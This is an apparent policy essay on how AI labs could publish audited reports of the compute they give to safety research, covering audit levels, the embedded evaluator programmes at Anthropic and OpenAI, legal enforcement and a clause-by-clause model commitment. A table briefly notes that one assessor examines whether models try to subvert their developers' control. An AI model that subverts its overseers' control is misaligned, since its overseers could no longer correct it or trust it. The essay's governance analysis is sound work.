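A compute allocation disclosure is a regular report of how a lab divides its compute among uses. Lifland argued on 10 November 2026 that labs should publish these reports and have outside auditors verify them, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen set out a procedure a week later. All three want to slow AI development, but the same records would show whether safety research got its promised share. The procedure goes like this:

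1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with the hours, the type of chip and the owner. For a research job, the log also points to the code and data, to the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and to any jobs and agents that it started in turn.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents.
3. It uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.
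4. It estimates how much compute was idle.
5. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, a sample of projects, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.
6. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The links between jobs will matter more as agents do more of the research. If a safety researcher's agent launches a hundred experiments that improve the next model, the auditor can follow the links and see what the compute was actually used for.

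Some customer traffic is harder to check because labs promise certain customers not to keep their prompts and answers. The log for these customers shows the hours and the account but has no transcript. A lab could disguise its own research as this kind of traffic. Without a transcript, the auditor can still check whether a real customer owns the account and pays the bills.

Reporting every two weeks makes it harder for a lab to leave safety research short of compute for most of a quarter. A lab that reported only quarterly averages could give safety 10 percent of its research compute for ten weeks and 53 percent for the last three, and still report about 20 percent. The safety team might not be able to use that much compute at the end.

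Dean and Larsen also expect a public report to improve checks inside the lab. The chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't publishing something false, particularly if false reports carried legal liability.

### The auditor's two tasks

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two checks. The first is that the compute the auditor can see is split as reported, and the second is that the lab has no compute hidden from the auditor. A lab could pass either check and fail the other.

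The imaginary lab with 70 research chips might really give 14 of them to safety. But if it also runs capability research on another 30 chips that never appear in the log, safety's true share is 14 percent instead of 20, even if every entry in the log is accurate.

To check the split, an auditor can pick jobs from the log and look at their code, owners and results. This won't reveal compute that was left out of the log. To find that, the auditor has to start from records the lab doesn't control, such as chip deliveries, electricity use and cloud providers' invoices, and trace them to the log. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a few cloud providers could confirm most of their total compute.

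Research done outside those contracts is harder to find, for example when a partner runs experiments for the lab or the lab uses another company's models. Dean and Larsen recommend that the lab state that it isn't doing this. The statement doesn't prove that it's true, but an executive who signs a false one can't later blame a misunderstanding about the definitions.

#### How large the error could be

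Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab that had to limit its capability research would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent, even under that pressure. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the proposal, so the 6 percent is best read as a rough target for auditors.

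An error limit of 6 percent of total compute would also be much looser for a safety promise than for a slowdown. For the imaginary lab, that is 6 chips. If the lab is supposed to hold capability research to 19 chips, an auditor who could be wrong by 6 can still tell that it has cut back a great deal from 64. But the lab's safety research uses only 4 chips, so the same error could more than double the safety figure. A commitment should therefore limit the error as a fraction of the safety figure.

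A lab with a safety promise is under less pressure to cheat than a lab under a cap, because it can keep expanding its capability research as long as its safety research grows too. So basic reporting and outside checks may be good enough to start with.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The two levels of assurance in emissions reporting differ in how much the auditor tests. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions, compares the figures with earlier ones and follows up anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor also tests the company's systems and traces a sample of the figures back to meters and invoices. Here is how the two levels could work for a compute disclosure:

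| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Reported split | Ask how staff classify jobs and compare safety's share with earlier quarters | Examine a random sample of jobs, including their code and owners |
| Missing compute | Compare the logged total with the lab's cloud bills | Get chip-hours directly from cloud providers and trace them to the log |
| Conclusion | The auditor found no sign that the figures are wrong | The figures are right, within a stated margin |

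Limited assurance is cheaper, but it is poor at detecting misclassified work if the lab has made the same error every quarter, because nothing in the figures looks unusual.

The climate evidence on assurance is limited. Bolay and colleagues examined whether verified companies made more progress on their targets, but not whether their figures were more accurate. The mismatched base-year figures in their data suggest that an auditor would find many errors.

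It is hard to study whether auditors catch errors in companies' emissions figures, because nobody knows the true emissions. Researchers can count how often companies later correct their figures, but frequent corrections could mean either that the figures were bad or that the auditor was good. Careful companies are probably also more likely to hire an auditor. A drafter should therefore not expect an outside audit by itself to raise safety's share of compute, and should decide how thorough the audit needs to be by asking which errors it would find.

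For most labs, limited assurance each quarter and reasonable assurance once a year would be a sensible combination. In the yearly audit, the auditor can closely examine randomly chosen weeks that the lab doesn't know in advance.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic plans to let outsiders monitor figures of this kind. In September 2026, it published an estimate that safety research used 6 percent of its research compute, and said it would embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic wrote that the evaluators would "monitor key metrics such as the ones in this piece". One of the piece's three measurements is how the company allocates compute, so the plan covers at least one resource figure.

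*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an essay from that month in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the role slightly differently. He wrote that the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training are aligned. A promised share of compute would be one of those commitments, but Anthropic would have to make the promise first.

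Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

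However, the October announcement cites compute information as an example of commercially sensitive material that Anthropic can't share publicly. The evaluators are supposed to see such information and publish their evidence and conclusions about risk. METR could therefore learn exactly how much compute safety research gets but not be free to publish the number.

METR's work so far gives some idea of what to expect from outside checks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR reviewed data on training compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to disclose that there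 were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic believed they hadn't. This is encouraging for anyone who wants METR to check a safety promise. But METR was studying acceleration and risk, so neither report is an audit of the 6 percent.

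### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI started a narrower programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
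| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

None of these assessments covers how OpenAI divides its compute, staff or money. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's offer of access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documents and some of its researchers. An auditor of a compute promise would want some of these, but would mainly need job logs, budgets and cloud contracts.

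Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publicly list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

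Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that make the agreement's terms confidential and require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. If an assessor can't disclose what it wasn't allowed to see, readers may assume that a narrow check was thorough.

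#### What the critics say

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk about anything substantive.

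OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots are happening and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but says that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

These restrictions would seriously weaken an audit of safety resources. The strongest evidence that OpenAI wasn't keeping its 2023 pledge was that leadership had refused the superalignment team's requests for chips, which the public learned only because employees spoke anonymously to a reporter. An auditor who could speak freely only to approved employees might never have heard about the refusals.

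OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. But a lab can't go back and give its researchers the chips they should have had last quarter, so a commitment shouldn't let it delay the report of a shortfall to fix the problem first.

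Even some outside proposals leave out the resources that labs commit to safety. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from an AI governance research group, recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents and the alignment of models. It also recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. An audit of safety resources could adopt the same schedule, reporting and dispute process.

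### Secrecy, cost and who pays the auditor

Labs have a fair reason to keep detailed compute figures secret, because the figures could help a rival guess when a lab is training its next model and how large it is. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

A lab can report safety's share of its compute without revealing the total. Anthropic has published a share for one week, and readers can't work out from it how many chips the company has. Frequent figures could reveal when a large training run began, because safety's share of research compute would drop. To avoid this, the lab could give the auditor the weekly figures and publish only the quarter's average and its lowest weekly figure, without identifying the week. The auditor can also remove details that would help a competitor from the project descriptions.

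Readers who can't see the total have to rely on the auditor, so the more a lab keeps secret, the more independent its auditor needs to be.

The cost looks small for a large lab. Suppose a permanent team of 20 auditors costs $20 million a year. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, so the audit would add about 0.05 percent to that spending. Smaller labs could start with one audit a year. Labs would also have to build the logging system, although they need much of the same information to schedule jobs and pay their cloud bills.

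A shortage of qualified people could be a bigger obstacle. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gyges argues that METR doesn't have enough staff to check even Anthropic. But much of a compute audit doesn't require expertise in AI safety. An accounting firm can match invoices to logs and test whether the lab could alter its records, leaving AI researchers to judge whether the projects the lab counts as safety work should count.

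An auditor paid by the lab has a reason to be lenient if it wants its contract renewed. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that the payment never depends on the results, but whether they get another contract might. Transluce avoids this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI covers only the cost of compute, equipment and temporary workspace.

Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if METR's staff had to be as independent as accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

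Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. A commitment should also protect the auditor's position. The lab can sign a contract for several years, pay the fees in advance and let a board committee or an outside body choose the auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes including auditing and embedded evaluators in legislation, which could make access a legal requirement. Without such a law, a lab can still shut its auditor out, but doing so quietly would be harder if the auditor had the right to announce it.

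### What the commitment should specify

- **Frequency.** The lab reports within 45 days of the end of each quarter and gives the average share and the lowest weekly share. The auditor can see the logs at any time.
- **Auditor.** The commitment names the auditor or says who chooses it, sets the length of the contract and excludes anyone with equity in the lab. The auditor discloses its other work for the lab and its staff's personal ties.
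- **Level of checking.** The auditor gives limited assurance each quarter and reasonable assurance each year, with a maximum error stated as a fraction of the safety figure.
- **Access.** The auditor can see all job logs, cloud contracts and classification decisions, and every request for safety compute, including those that managers refused. Any employee can speak to the auditor in private, without approval.
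- **Redactions.** The lab may remove commercial details, but never the promised share, the share it delivered, the auditor's opinion or the list of things the auditor asked for and didn't get.
- **Unresolved discrepancies.** The auditor publishes the size of each one and what the lab said about it. Until the lab explains it, any missing compute counts as capability research.

For example, suppose a lab's logs show 70 units of research compute, 14 of them for safety, but its cloud providers' records show 5 more units that nobody can account for. The lab would like to report 14 out of 70, or 20 percent. Under the last rule, it reports 14 out of 75, or 18.7 percent, and must give safety work another unit to reach 20 percent unless it can show what the unexplained compute was for.

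## Controlling amendments and attaching consequences

Even if an auditor shows that a lab gave safety 18.7 percent of its research compute instead of the promised 20, the lab can refuse to provide the rest or lower the promise to 18 percent. A commitment therefore also needs rules about who may change it and what the lab owes when it falls short.

### Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

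Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) describes how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter ones planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. The company also added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

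Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic might have had to stop development if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, so its staff were under pressure to conclude that the model hadn't.

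Critics mostly object that Anthropic had let people believe its policy was binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

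Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, so the company didn't break its rules by making one. But some employees had talked about the policy as if the company couldn't back out, and outsiders relied on what they said. Labs should explain near the top of a commitment how they can change it.

Two smaller amendments, both listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), are more relevant to dilution. The original policy mentioned using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, the attempt to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement because it had found that specific methods can go out of date. In July 2026 it stopped promising to share completely unredacted risk reports with all regular staff and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead, partly because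 the company was growing. This changed the commitment from a share of staff to a fixed minimum, which doesn't grow with the company.

By July Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions, five of them since February. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

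### Who can enforce a promise

A lab can put the same commitment on safety compute in several places, and its choice determines who can act if the lab breaks it.

| Where the promise appears | Who can enforce it | What the rules require on resources | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company blog post | Nobody has a clear right to | Nothing | Whenever the lab likes |
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | No amounts | The lab publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
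| EU code of practice | European Commission, through the AI Act | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute | The lab records how and why its framework changed |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Staff and resources for OpenAI's nonprofit, without figures | OpenAI can't rewrite them alone |
| Securities filing | Investors and the securities regulator | No safety share | The lab files an update |
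| Contract with an investor or customer | The other party | Whatever the contract specifies | Both parties agree |

#### California's SB 53

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including cybersecurity and internal governance (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The list does not include any amount of compute, staff or money. However, a lab has to follow whatever its framework promises, so a lab that promised a 20 percent share there could face a penalty for giving less. Putting a promise in the framework is probably the easiest way to give it legal force today.

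The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is tiny for a large lab. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 13 minutes. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, and exempted false statements that a lab makes reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue. A lab can also lower its promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

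The law protects some employees who report violations, which could help if managers refuse requests for safety compute. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and many safety researchers may not qualify.

Dean and Larsen want labs to put their compute disclosures in the SB 53 framework first, and later in financial disclosures or under a regulation with penalties large enough to deter false reports.

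#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a signatory's management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and compute to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. These resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

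This wording shouldn't become weaker as a lab grows, because more dangerous models require more resources. But nobody can calculate what is appropriate, and a lab could satisfy the measure by funding its risk managers without giving more compute to safety research.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could ask a lab how much compute its risk managers get and why that is enough. A lab that had published a share of compute for them would find it harder to defend a lower figure.

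#### OpenAI's restructuring agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a public mission as well as to shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The agreement with California, recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), keeps OpenAI's nonprofit in control of the new company.

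One concession requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reviewed all 20 concessions in September and rated this one "potentially noncompliant". It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The contract that sets out the support isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI owes.

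The coalition rated OpenAI compliant on 5 of the 20 concessions and presumed it was complying with another 8. The other 7 were in doubt, only partly met or not yet due. The coalition isn't neutral, but many of its low ratings come from a lack of public information, which OpenAI could fix by publishing more.

The concessions that name a person, a date or a power are much easier to judge. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board. Anyone can check this, and by September only one director met this condition. The nonprofit's safety committee can also delay model releases, and its chair testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice.

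These agreements show that a state official can get binding terms from a lab that needs permission for something. They don't promise safety research any share of OpenAI's compute, but a future agreement could specify one.

#### Securities filings and contracts

A securities filing is a good place to report how much compute safety received, because US investors can sue over materially false statements and the lab's lawyers will check the figure. It is less useful for a promise about future years. Labs warn that results may differ from their plans, and US law protects many forecasts that come with such warnings. Investors would also have to show that the false statement mattered to them financially, which is difficult if giving safety less compute raised profits.

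A contract can make a company pay for missing a target without anyone proving that it lied, as Enel's bonds did, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter a miss. Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion on terms that raise the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point if it misses its safety share. A miss costs it $25 million a year. If the lab spends $24 billion a year on research compute, roughly Anthropic's current rate if research gets 60 percent of its compute, falling short by one percentage point frees $240 million worth of compute, almost ten times the penalty.

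Customers are less reliable enforcers than lenders because they compete with safety research for the same chips and might waive the clause in return for more capacity. A contract could avoid this by also letting an independent nonprofit enforce the clause and requiring the nonprofit's consent to any waiver.

For a lab willing to be bound, the best combination is to put the promise in its SB 53 framework, report the results in its securities filings and agree to penalties in a contract. The wording should be identical in all three, so the lab can't point to the weakest version if it breaks the promise.

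### Rules for changing the commitment

A lab should be free to strengthen its commitment at any time. The rules below apply only to changes that would reduce the compute safety gets or make the figures harder to check. If the lab and its auditor disagree about whether a change does either, the rules should apply.

The first rule is a 90-day notice period, which would give employees, the auditor and regulators time to object before a change takes effect. OpenAI's nonprofit has to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, while SB 53 lets a lab explain a change afterwards. A lab that finds a flaw in its commitment would have to keep it for another three months, but that is a small drawback for a promise meant to last years.

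Somebody other than management should also have to approve the change. Under the RSP, Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about amendments, though the Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports. A safety commitment should require trustees to approve amendments, and those trustees need to be independent of the people asking for the change. OpenAI's nonprofit has to approve some changes at the company in writing, but in September all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

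When a lab amends a commitment, it should publish its reasons and a calculation of the amendment's effect. Both SB 53 and the EU code require reasons, but a lab can give a plausible reason for almost any change. Requiring the lab to apply the new wording to the last four quarters makes the effect harder to hide. For example, the lab might have to report that safety received 20 units of compute under the old definition and would have been owed only 13 under the new one.

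Changes to a commitment should not apply retroactively. Suppose a lab commits 20 percent to safety this year, delivers 12 percent, and then lowers the commitment to 12 percent from the start of the year. Its records would then show no shortfall for the year. If changes apply only to future quarters, the lab still owes the missing 8 percentage points.

These rules must also cover changes to the rules themselves. Otherwise a lab could remove the notice period one day and lower the share the next.

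A promise can also fail because nobody updates it. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI hadn't revised its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, in 17 months, although the framework commits the company to a review at least once a year. The framework still didn't reflect OpenAI's restructuring. A safety resource commitment should set a yearly review date and keep the old terms in force if the lab misses it.

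### What a lab should owe after a shortfall

The simplest consequence is that the lab makes up the missing compute. If the shortfall carries over in percentage points, a lab that gave safety 14 percent of its compute this year instead of 20 owes 26 percent next year.

Late compute is still worth less than compute delivered on time, because it can't help with models the lab has already trained or released. A 25% surcharge would compensate for some of this by raising the debt from 6 points to 7.5. The lab may need to spread a large debt over two years so that the safety team can use the extra chips well, but the commitment shouldn't expire until the lab has cleared the debt.

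#### Payments to an outside fund

If the lab still hasn't caught up after a year, it could owe money to an independent fund for safety research. The payment could be:

payment = k × missing share × yearly spending on research compute

With k set to 1, a lab that spends $24 billion on research compute and is 2 percentage points short pays $480 million. The lab might be glad to pay this. Based on earlier figures, Anthropic's customers appear to pay more than seven dollars for each dollar it spends on compute to serve them. If the lab could sell the missing compute at that rate, it would bring in over $3 billion.

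Setting k to 7 would remove the profit but make the payment so large that few labs would agree to it. A better solution is to keep k at 1 and not let the payment cancel the debt, so the lab pays the fund and still owes the chips to safety work.

The payment should be automatic, so that the lab can't delay it by arguing about whose fault the shortfall was. The lab can deposit the money in advance with a third party, which releases it to the fund when the auditor reports that the deadline has passed. The lab also shouldn't choose who receives grants from the fund, because it could then use the penalty to pay for research it wanted anyway.

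#### An officer who signs for the figures

Several OpenAI executives reportedly helped refuse the superalignment team's requests for chips, and nobody had to sign a statement that the company was keeping its pledge. A commitment can name an officer to certify each quarter's figures, much as US law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes close to this role, since the job includes overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". But the officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it, and the person who certifies safety's share shouldn't also decide what counts toward it.

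The officer who reports a shortfall also needs enough power to fix it. At most labs, that is the executive who approves the compute budget. The head of safety should sign a separate statement on whether the team received the resources shown in the figures. If the two statements disagree, the lab should publish both.

A certificate also helps with enforcement. SB 53 bans materially false statements about a lab's compliance with its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An officer who certified a specific number after receiving the auditor's figures will have trouble claiming that an error was an honest mistake.

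### Whether penalties lead labs to promise less

Labs may respond to amendment controls and penalties by promising very little. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version of the RSP if he had known that people would see later changes as dishonorable. Fines would presumably make labs more cautious than embarrassment alone.

Labs already seem to promise less in documents that carry penalties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on testing, while the new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Anthropic also has a separate framework for its legal obligations, according to Williams and Freund, so a promise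 in the RSP isn't necessarily enforceable under SB 53.

A smaller promise can be better if the lab keeps it. OpenAI pledged 20 percent and reportedly gave the superalignment team 1 to 2 percent. A binding promise of 5 percent of the same total would have given the team more than twice as much.

Labs can also separate what they guarantee from what they hope to achieve. A lab that currently gives safety 6 percent of its research compute could guarantee 10 percent, with penalties for falling short, and publish a target of 20 percent with no penalties attached. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. The lab must report the two numbers separately, or the press will repeat the 20 percent without mentioning that only half of it is guaranteed.

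Karnofsky's strongest argument against rigid promises applies less to compute commitments than to the RSP. He thinks a good target is ambitious but achievable, and that some of the old policy's goals, such as protecting models from theft by the best-resourced governments, were out of reach in the time available. A lab can always give safety 10 percent of its research compute, because it controls the chips. The chips might do more good elsewhere, but the safety team can exchange them for staff or grants if the commitment allows it.

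Competition is a harder objection to dismiss, because a lab that gives safety more compute has less for everything else. A lab could guarantee a base share regardless of what rivals do, and a higher share once named rivals publish audited figures at the same level. The RSP contains conditional promises of this kind, including one to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable.

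### An emergency clause

A lab may sometimes have a good reason to give safety less than it promised. The danger is that the exception gradually replaces the rule, as happened with the RSP. Williams and Freund trace how its exception changed:

- In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.
- In the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.
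- In 2026, it made the lower level of safeguards its starting point. It would adopt the stricter ones only if competitors did too, or if it had a clear lead.

The 2023 exception covered a rare event, while the second exception covered ordinary competition between labs. An exception to a commitment of safety resources should therefore not cover competitors' actions or surges in customer demand. Late chip deliveries don't need an exception, because a lab that promised a share of its current compute owes less when it has fewer chips.

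The clause should instead list events that outsiders can confirm, such as the sudden loss of a data center, a government order to hand over computing capacity or a security breach that forces the lab to shut down part of its research. It also needs limits:

- The trustees must approve its use within a week, and the lab must announce it publicly.
- It lasts for one quarter, and the lab can use it at most twice in two years.
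- Safety still gets at least half its promised share.
- The lab makes up the missing compute afterwards, without the surcharge.

The last limit matters more than it seems. Suppose a lab promises 20 percent of its compute to safety but gives only 10 percent in two of eight quarters because of emergencies. The quarterly shares average 17.5 percent. But if the lab's compute quadruples each year and the emergencies come in the last two quarters, those quarters account for more than half of the compute used over the two years, and safety gets only 14.7 percent of the total.

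## A model commitment, tested over five years

The commitment below is for Marlow, an invented lab that uses 100 units of research compute in the commitment's first year and gives 10 of them to safety. A unit is a fixed number of chip-hours. The figures are invented too, and a real lab would need its own.

Marlow's 10 percent is ambitious but not far-fetched. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic estimated its own share at about 6 percent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum for safety research that starts at around 5 percent of all compute and could later rise to 25 percent. For a lab that uses 70 percent of its compute for research, the 5 percent minimum equals about 7 percent of research compute.

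The text covers only compute, so Marlow would need similar clauses for staff and outside grants. It also leaves out the capability-linked increases that ptd proposes, so that the test shows the effect of growth alone.

### The text, clause by clause

> **Clause 1, resource and total.** The Lab promises compute, which it measures each quarter in H100-equivalent chip-hours, using the conversion ratios in the annex. Research compute means all compute available to the Lab, whoever owns the chips, including compute that others use to run research for it, minus compute the Lab can show it used to serve outside users and minus idle compute up to 10 percent of the total. Customer work that later feeds into training counts as research.

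This stops Marlow from shrinking the total by renting chips or moving experiments to a partner, but it requires a system that logs every job.

> Clause 2, share. Each quarter, the Lab gives safety research at least 10 percent of that quarter's research compute, at the same priority as other research. The percentage applies to each type of chip unless the safety team agrees to a trade.

Growth can't dilute this promise, because Marlow has to give safety one of every ten research chips it adds, including the newest.

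> **Clause 3, ratchet.** If the amounts owed for a year's four quarters total less than the Lab owed for any earlier year, the Lab owes the highest earlier amount instead, up to 40 percent of the year's research compute. Catch-up compute under clause 9 does not raise this floor.

The ratchet protects safety research when Marlow cuts its research or moves chips to customers. Marlow owes nothing extra while it grows, but in a contraction it gives up chips and also loses some secrecy, because the percentage owed shows how far research compute has fallen. If Marlow reports that it owes 15 percent instead of 10, anyone can work out that its research compute is a third below its peak.

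> **Clause 4. Counted work.** Safety research means research whose main purpose is to find, understand or prevent harmful behaviour in AI models, and which the Lab does not expect to make models more capable. Monitoring, misuse classifiers, security, production training and legally required work do not count. Projects that are mixed or hard to classify count as capability research. The Lab may not change this definition during the term.

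Without this clause, Marlow could reach 10 percent by relabelling work it already does. The clause's main drawback is that it makes Marlow look worse than rivals that count more loosely.

> **Clause 5. Recalculation.** The baseline is the four quarters before this commitment begins. The Lab restates the baseline within two quarters of any merger, sale, change of method or error that brings the combined changes since the last restatement to 5 percent or more of the total or of the safety figure. The Lab never restates it for ordinary growth. Acquired compute counts toward the total from the day the deal closes. A restatement may raise the promised share but not lower it.

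Marlow therefore can't buy a firm that does little safety research and adopt that firm's lower share as its own. The drawback is that Marlow has to find safety compute right after a deal to match the research it has just taken over.

> **Clause 6, reporting.** Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, the Lab publishes the share it owed, the average share it gave, the lowest weekly share, and the original and restated baselines. It describes 30 counted projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. At the end of the term, it states whether it kept the commitment.

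A promise with these duties can't disappear without notice, as almost a third of companies' climate targets for 2020 did. The drawbacks for Marlow are that it has to report a bad quarter and that its rivals learn a little about its safety projects.

> Clause 7, audit. Trustees with no job or equity at the Lab appoint an outside auditor for a three-year term. The auditor gives limited assurance each quarter, and reasonable assurance each year, that the safety figure is off by no more than 5 percent. It may see all job logs, cloud invoices and requests for safety compute, including refused ones, and may speak to any employee in private. Compute that nobody can explain counts as capability research. Nobody who worked on the audit may join the Lab for a year afterwards.

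This clause covers the case where the published figures are wrong, and it requires Marlow to pay fees and give up a good deal of privacy. Nothing it requires is unusual. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what outsiders could verify now or soon, and OpenAI already has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its outside assessors. In return, Marlow may gain its competitors' trust. Dean and Larsen argue that verified figures let competitors trust a lab that says it is slowing down, which could encourage them to slow down too, and the same may be true of a safety share.

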